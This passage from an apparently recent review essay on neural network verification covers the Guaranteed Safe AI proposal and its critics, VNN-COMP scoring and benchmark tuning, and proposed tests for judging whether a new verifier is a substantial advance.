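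They also trained a second network with an extra loss term that penalises violations of the property. It satisfied the property far more often on attacked images than the first network did, but NNV's bounds were no tighter. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, would have needed modification because it expected a classifier and this network outputs coordinates. Of the four verifiers they managed to install through a common interface, one returned "unknown", two did not support the network's operations and one crashed.

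Some of these problems have probably eased since 2024, because tools now support more kinds of layer. But developers will probably still have to choose an architecture with verification in mind before they train the network, which is the main lesson Bukhari and colleagues draw. They also note that even a successful proof would have given no real guarantee for a new stretch of track.

### Guaranteed safe AI

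*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to give AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that closed-loop verification gives a controller. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the quadrotor benchmark, the world model is the equations of flight, the specification is the target height, and the verifier is CORA.

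"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a world model is necessary because, without one, we can only verify which outputs follow from which inputs. For example, whether a piece of advice harms someone depends on what happens after the system gives it. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible effects rather than too few.

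Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, near the bottom, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read. A system does not need the top level of each to qualify.

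Their examples also vary in ambition. One is translating code from C to Rust with a proof that both programs do the same thing. Another is a self-driving car with a rulebook, a model of traffic, and monitors that switch to a backup controller when the model's assumptions stop holding. Because nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The pilot's choice of accelerations in the collision-avoidance benchmark is a small example of such a set, and even there the tools avoided covering all of it.

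### The critics' case

Critics argue that most of the difficulty lies in building the world model and writing the specification, so better verifiers would solve the smaller part of the problem. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could derive what will happen. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough for a proof to give strong guarantees about the real world.

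Dalrymple and colleagues' own proposal for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens illustrates the dispute. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, engineers might well prove that a machine never produces them. But no proof about the machine can show whether a sequence missing from the list would make people ill, because that depends on human biology.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder position. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

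Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to an anticipated objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model therefore has to be very accurate if n is large. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1% guarantees only a 37% probability of safety, while an ε of one in a million guarantees 99.9%.

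Their second reply is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. So if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because a harmful plan has to work along only one path, while a proof of safety has to cover every path events could take. People also might not be able to audit a model inside a powerful AI system.

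They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then check the assumptions one by one, which is a real advantage. But the assumptions may still be false, and where they are the largest source of error, a proof adds little to our confidence in the result.

Proponents expect AI to help with specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate definitions of harm disagree. They also hope that AI systems will do much of the work of writing proofs. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that analysed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, but argues from it that general AI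 without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. However, addition has a complete one-line specification, and no such specification exists for "do no harm".

Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which committed £59 million to this agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's plans include tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and trial applications in bounded fields such as energy networks. The choice of bounded fields fits the evidence from closed-loop verification, where proofs succeed if engineers already have good equations for the system being controlled.

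The world models that the proposal needs mostly do not exist yet for open-ended settings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, and cites early results in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make such a model safe, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or plans can still lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model learns from the results.

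## What would count as a substantial improvement?

Researchers usually present a new verifier by reporting a higher competition score, a shorter average running time or a few more points of certified accuracy. All of these numbers can improve while verifiers can still answer only much the same questions.

### Why a higher score is weak evidence

A VNN-COMP score depends on which other tools enter. On the vision transformers in 2026, ACT set the top score by claiming 200 proofs, which may be unsound. α,β-CROWN therefore got 61.5 points for 123 proofs that would have earned 100 if ACT had not entered. A much better tool would also distort the scores. A verifier that settled all 3,373 regular instances, including the 209 that α,β-CROWN did not settle, would score 2,400, only 2% more than the 2,344 that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN. If that verifier entered, α,β-CROWN's score would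 fall to about 2,216.

A tool's rank can also depend on the scoring rule. When Kaulen and colleagues applied a second scoring scheme in their report on the 2025 competition, NNV and nnenum swapped places.

Developers also tune their tools to the benchmarks. In 2025 they had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which prevents tuning to individual instances but not to a familiar family of networks. Many of the families are probably familiar, since 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names. NNV's developers write that they tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say that their tool needs no tuning, so a comparison of the two partly measures how much work the developers put into the settings. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one with collaborators, which is legitimate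 but means that the team knows those problems unusually well.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) is an independent comparison of tools for verifying local robustness, some of which run on CPUs and others on GPUs. In both groups, the best tool varied with the network, the data set and the perturbation radius, and some tools could not read some types of network. The paper concluded that running several verifiers in parallel, or choosing one for each problem, had major potential.

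By 2026 that conclusion looked weaker, at least for whole benchmarks. Another tool settled more instances than α,β-CROWN on only two regular benchmarks. Vibecheck settled one more on TinyImageNet, and ACT settled more on the vision transformers, but with doubtful proofs. However, α,β-CROWN's developers had chosen its settings, and an ordinary user might get much worse results. Konstantin Kaulen said he wrote SuperSimple partly because leading verifiers are difficult to configure, and in 2026 he and Holger Hoos published a method that configures α,β-CROWN automatically. Better default settings could help most users more than a better algorithm, but they would barely affect the competition results.

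Sometimes it is unclear which answers are right. On a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. These add up to 51, so at least one property must have received both answers. Yet none of these tools lost points, probably because the competition tolerates counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation.

Many instances are also easy. SuperSimple settled 46% of them. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built Relusplitter because they thought many benchmarks had become too easy or too hard to distinguish good verifiers. They rewrote networks from ACAS Xu and sets of image classifiers, and tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions. Any drop in a verifier's success rate from the original networks to the rewritten ones shows how much unstable units reduce its performance.

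The current set no longer separates α,β-CROWN from Vibecheck, although Li and Nguyen could make it harder by rewriting more units. Troxell and colleagues point out that what is known or unknown about the originals carries over to the rewritten instances, and that the method varies only one source of difficulty. A verifier could also recognise and undo the rewriting, which would raise its score on this set without helping on any trained network.

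Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year and involve less tuning. A simple way to track progress would be to run the winning tools of earlier years, unchanged, on each year's new instances and on the same machines, so that any difference in results comes from the software alone.

### How much a better verifier could still gain

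In Kaulen's runs of α,β-CROWN on six networks from certified training, verification of every correctly classified image ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A better verifier can turn timeouts into proofs, but it can't remove a genuine counterexample, so the most it could add to certified accuracy is the share of test images that timed out.

| Network | Certified now | Timeouts | Highest possible |
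|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, a better verifier could reverse the ranking of the two CIFAR-10 networks by certified accuracy. If the same share of each network's timeouts were robust, the wide network would overtake the standard one once that share passed about 74%. This is quite plausible, because α,β-CROWN attacks each image before trying to verify it, so the timeouts are all images on which the attack failed. Anyone who now chooses the standard network for its higher certified accuracy may be choosing the less robust one.

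At 8/255, even a perfect verifier would add at most 1.34 points to the standard network's certified accuracy, so any larger gain has to come from training. Readers can also use the table to catch errors. If someone claimed 40% certified accuracy for that network, some of the proofs would have to be false, because α,β-CROWN has already found counterexamples for about 20% of the images and the network misclassifies another 43%.

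Results on TinyImageNet show how much training can matter. The best network that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained for their comparison of training methods has a certified accuracy of 30.67%, higher than even a perfect verifier could certify for the competition's standard network. But its clean accuracy is about 1.5 points lower.

### What different people would accept

People who build verifiers mostly want to prove more hard properties with the same compute. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a gain in the typical way. It adds a step to α,β-CROWN that looks ahead before splitting, and tests it on four sets of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The modified program proved more properties in less time on all four sets, and the extra step took at most 6% of the running time. The initial attack found every counterexample that either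 version found, so the whole gain was in proofs, which makes the result more informative than a rise in the total number of instances settled.

Robustness researchers want higher certified accuracy without losing clean accuracy. A reasonable minimum is a gain of about four points over older methods given the same amount of tuning. Better settings alone raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by 3.8 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255, so a smaller gain over published results could come entirely from better settings. This threshold is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

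A certification authority cares less about how many benchmarks are solved than about whether a proof can replace a test it would otherwise require. Collins Aerospace contributed its networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts partly because new aviation products need regulatory approval. The robustness properties allow changes of 5% to 40% in up to 16 sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026. A better verifier could not settle any more instances of this benchmark, but it would be a real advance if an authority accepted the proofs in place of some testing.

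Alignment theorists, such as those at the Alignment Research Center, want a way to estimate rare failures that takes less computation than sampling. More proofs of local robustness would not help them much. Critics of formal guarantees want the verified property to describe a real harm. They could reasonably dismiss a verifier that proves many networks stable under tiny changes to pixels, but take an interest in one that proves even one useful fact about how a deployed system treats people.

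### Seven tests

The following tests cover most of what these groups ask for, though no single measure would satisfy every group. All the thresholds in the table are new proposals that no competition or regulator has adopted.

| Test | What to measure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | Proofs of properties that the best existing tools leave open, at the same cost | Half of the open properties that could still be true |
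| Unseen instances | The same gain on networks made after the developers froze their code | Four-fifths of the gain remains |
| Known answers | False proofs of properties known to be false, with attacks switched off | None in 3,000 |
| Checkable proofs | Proofs that a separate program accepts | Every proof that no other tool can produce |
| Scaling curve | How many unstable units it takes to double the running time | Twice as many as before |
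| New kind of property | Proofs of a type that existing tools rarely manage | From under 10% to over half |
| Real decision | What a responsible person did differently because of the result | A proof replaced a required test, or a result stopped a release |

Settling half of the open properties would be difficult, but past results suggest that it is possible. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, β-CROWN, from 2021, left open some properties that might have been provable. By 2025, cutting planes and clipping had proved 25%, 55% and 78% of those properties on the three sets of networks. A single method that proved half of the remainder would therefore match several years of work by a strong group.

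The easiest way to game this test is to compare the new tool with an old version of a rival, or with a rival on its default settings. Differences in hardware can also distort results. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas* used one large GPU for each benchmark, but also 96 processor cores, three times as many as the competition's larger GPU machine has. Both versions of α,β-CROWN ran on the same hardware, so the comparison between them is fair, but their absolute times would be hard to compare with anyone else's. A fair comparison would also include any computation a method needs before the first instance. *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train the rule that chooses which unit to split on.

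Testing the gain on unseen instances guards against tuning. Somebody outside the team should train the networks after the developers have submitted their code, and the tool should use one configuration throughout. Some of the gain will usually disappear because of chance or a new type of layer, so requiring four-fifths of it to remain seems fairer than requiring all of it. A team could still prepare for this test if it knew who would make the networks and what that person had made before.

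The threshold of 3,000 known answers comes from the 3/n rule. The original SoundnessBench had 206 false properties, so a tool that made no mistakes on them could still prove up to about 1.5% of similar false properties. With 3,000, that falls to 0.1%. Bugs tend to affect particular layers, so the set also has to cover every type of layer the tool is claimed to support. Attacks must be turned off so the tool has to attempt the proof. If the claim is about a deployed program, the set should also include networks that exploit rounding, like those Szász and colleagues used to test β-CROWN, on which it reported 97% robust accuracy.

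Certificates matter most when only one tool can prove a property, as may be the case for up to 77 of ACT's 200 proofs, because no other tool's result supports the proof. When four tools prove the same property, all four would have to be wrong for the result to be false, though a bug in a shared library could cause that. The checker should read the original network file, because a developer could otherwise supply valid certificates for a network that the verifier has simplified incorrectly.

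### Speed and growth

A constant speedup helps much less than slower growth in the running time. Suppose a verifier needs 1 second for a network with 100 unstable units, and its time doubles with every 10 more. Within 1,000 seconds it can handle about 200 units. A version ten times faster can handle about 233. Another method that also needs 1 second for 100 units, but whose time doubles only with every 20 more, can handle about 300, and its lead grows with the time limit. Hardware and better engineering regularly deliver constant speedups, but verifying much larger networks would require slower growth.

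To measure growth, researchers need instances that become harder while everything else stays the same. Relusplitter provides some, and Troxell and colleagues provide others whose answers they know in advance. One of their constructions uses pairs of units such as

```
ReLU(x + 0.1)   and   ReLU(0.1 − x),      for x between −1 and 1
```

Either unit can be inactive, but never both at once, so the larger of the two outputs is always at least 0.1. Interval bounds don't capture this because they are computed for each unit separately. The property stays true however many pairs researchers add. Troxell and colleagues also propose a "difficulty profile", a set of measurements that help show whether a verifier's difficulty comes from loose bounds, complicated geometry or something else.

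A team could game the scaling test by making networks larger without making them harder to verify. For example, it could put a billion parameters behind the constant first layer in Troxell and colleagues' construction and claim the largest proof to date. The horizontal axis should show something that affects difficulty, such as the number of unstable units or the perturbation radius, rather than the parameter count.

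To be a substantial improvement, a method for estimating the rate of rare failures in trained networks must need computation that grows more slowly than sampling's as failures become rarer. A first threshold could be to estimate a rate of one in a million with a tenth of the computation that sampling needs for the same accuracy. Researchers could check the estimate against about 100 million samples. They would have to measure the error relative to the true rate, because an estimator that always answers zero would have an absolute error of only one in a million.

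### New properties and real decisions

Verifying a new kind of property can be a large advance even if the networks are small. Work on relational properties, which compare two runs or two networks, illustrates the difference between verifying a new kind of property and improving on existing methods. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits on relations between the units of the two runs instead of on each unit separately. On a set of road-sign classifiers, it settled 33 instances, while two versions that split on individual units settled 23 and 24. On one set of digit classifiers, it settled about twice as many as those versions. It also needed fewer cases, although the method is not complete. These results are good, but they fall short of the proposed threshold for a new kind of property because the simpler versions could already settle many of the instances.

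A tool can easily appear to pass if the properties it is tested on are false. Four benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 needed the new property format. Two of them apparently contained only false properties, and all 80 of α,β-CROWN's proofs in the new format came from the other two. In one of the benchmarks with only false properties, which tested monotonicity for ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Finding counterexamples is useful, but it doesn't show whether the tools could have proved such properties if they had been true.

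The final test, whether verification changes a decision, is the only one that would satisfy most critics. It is also the hardest to measure, because a company could attach a proof to a decision it had already made. To prevent this, the person responsible should write down beforehand which result would change the decision and what harm the property is supposed to rule out. Verification would pass the test if a regulator then dropped 1,000 hours of testing because of the proof, or if a company delayed a product because of a counterexample.

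Few methods would pass all seven tests. A workable rule is to call an advance substantial if others can trust its answers, its gain holds on unseen instances, and it passes at least one of four tests: equal compute, scaling, new kinds of property, or real decisions. For a statistical method, a valid theorem and a repeatable experiment can replace certificates.

### How past advances would have fared

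In 2017, Reluplex would have met the criterion of proving new kinds of property, but not the criterion of trust. It proved collision-avoidance requirements that engineers had written for their own purposes, on networks with 300 units, when the earliest method had managed about 20. Faster computers can't explain that increase, because verification time grows exponentially with the number of units, so extra speed adds only a few. However, Reluplex's arithmetic did not guarantee soundness, it produced no certificates, and it was tested on a single family of networks. Its importance became clearer as others built on it. By 2021 the field had a textbook, Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, and VNN-COMP still uses the benchmark that grew out of Reluplex's test case.

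Branch and bound on GPUs shows that a method's first measured gain can be a poor guide to its later value. In 2020 Xu and colleagues reported a speedup of at most three times over the best complete verifiers, which would probably not have met the threshold for equal compute. But the approach could use every later improvement in bounds and hardware. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, reports that α,β-CROWN can now process tens of thousands of cases at once, equivalent to about 15 levels of splitting. This parallelism alone would not help much with 800 unstable units, so the tighter bounds, which make many splits unnecessary, probably matter more. α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021 on changing benchmarks, which is fairly good evidence that it performs well on unseen instances. Its record on trust is mixed because of the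 pooling bug, now fixed, and the networks that exploit rounding.

Randomized smoothing has the strongest result on scaling. It runs the network a fixed number of times per input, so the compute it needs grows only in proportion to that of a single run, and it certified ImageNet classifiers years before deterministic methods approached the same accuracy. A theorem supports its certificates, and anyone can repeat the sampling, but with a 0.1% chance of error per image, we should still expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 images. The guarantee also applies to a new classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, and not to the original network. Randomized smoothing is therefore a substantial advance in building classifiers with guarantees, but not in verifying the networks that people already use.

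Vibecheck would not count as an advance in verification. It settled 56 fewer regular instances than α,β-CROWN and proved fewer properties. It may also depend somewhat on familiar benchmarks. On the eight benchmarks with 2026 in their names, Vibecheck settled 5.5% fewer instances than α,β-CROWN (413 against 437), compared with 1.5% fewer on the other 20 regular benchmarks. Half of the difference on the newer benchmarks came from a single one in the new property format, so incomplete support for the format could also explain it. Vibecheck's main achievement, which the tests do not measure, is how little time it took to build a competitive verifier. Its indirect effect could be larger than its score suggests if that speed leads to many more verifiers or to quicker trials of new ideas.

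### A verifier that is "ten times faster"

A tenfold speedup in a verifier may be only a small improvement, depending on which instances were timed. Suppose the best existing tool settles 90 of 100 instances in 1 second each and fails on the other ten after 100 seconds each. If a new tool settles the same 90 in 0.1 seconds each and still fails on the other ten after 100 seconds each, its developer can truthfully report a tenfold speedup on the instances it settles. But the total time falls only from 1,090 to 1,009 seconds, and the new tool proves nothing that the old one didn't.

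Even if the new tool is ten times faster on every instance, the benefit depends on how running time grows as problems get harder. In the worst case, each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so checking ten times more cases in the same time allows only about three more levels. The effect on the perturbation radius is harder to predict. For one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. If the time grows as a power of the radius, a tenfold speedup would extend the provable radius from 0.1 to about 0.2 in the same time. If it grows exponentially, the radius would reach only about 0.127. Two measurements aren't enough to determine which is right, so a curve showing how running time scales is more useful than a single speedup ratio.

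The same speedup has different effects on other kinds of verification. In randomized smoothing, ten times more samples would raise the largest certifiable radius by 14%, from about 3.8σ to 4.35σ. In random testing, ten times more tests without a failure would make the upper bound on the failure rate ten times lower.

On Kaulen's six networks, a tool ten times faster could produce the same results with a limit of 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000. This would cut the computing time spent on timeouts from 35 days to three and a half, a worthwhile improvement, especially for researchers who evaluate many networks. Alternatively, they could keep the 1,000-second limit and try to settle more images, but for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 the gain could not exceed 1.34 points.

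The company could greatly strengthen its claim by publishing how many properties only its tool can prove, along with certificates for them. If that number were zero, the tool would be faster but could not prove anything new. If it were large on networks the company had never seen, the tool could be a substantial advance even if it were slower on average.
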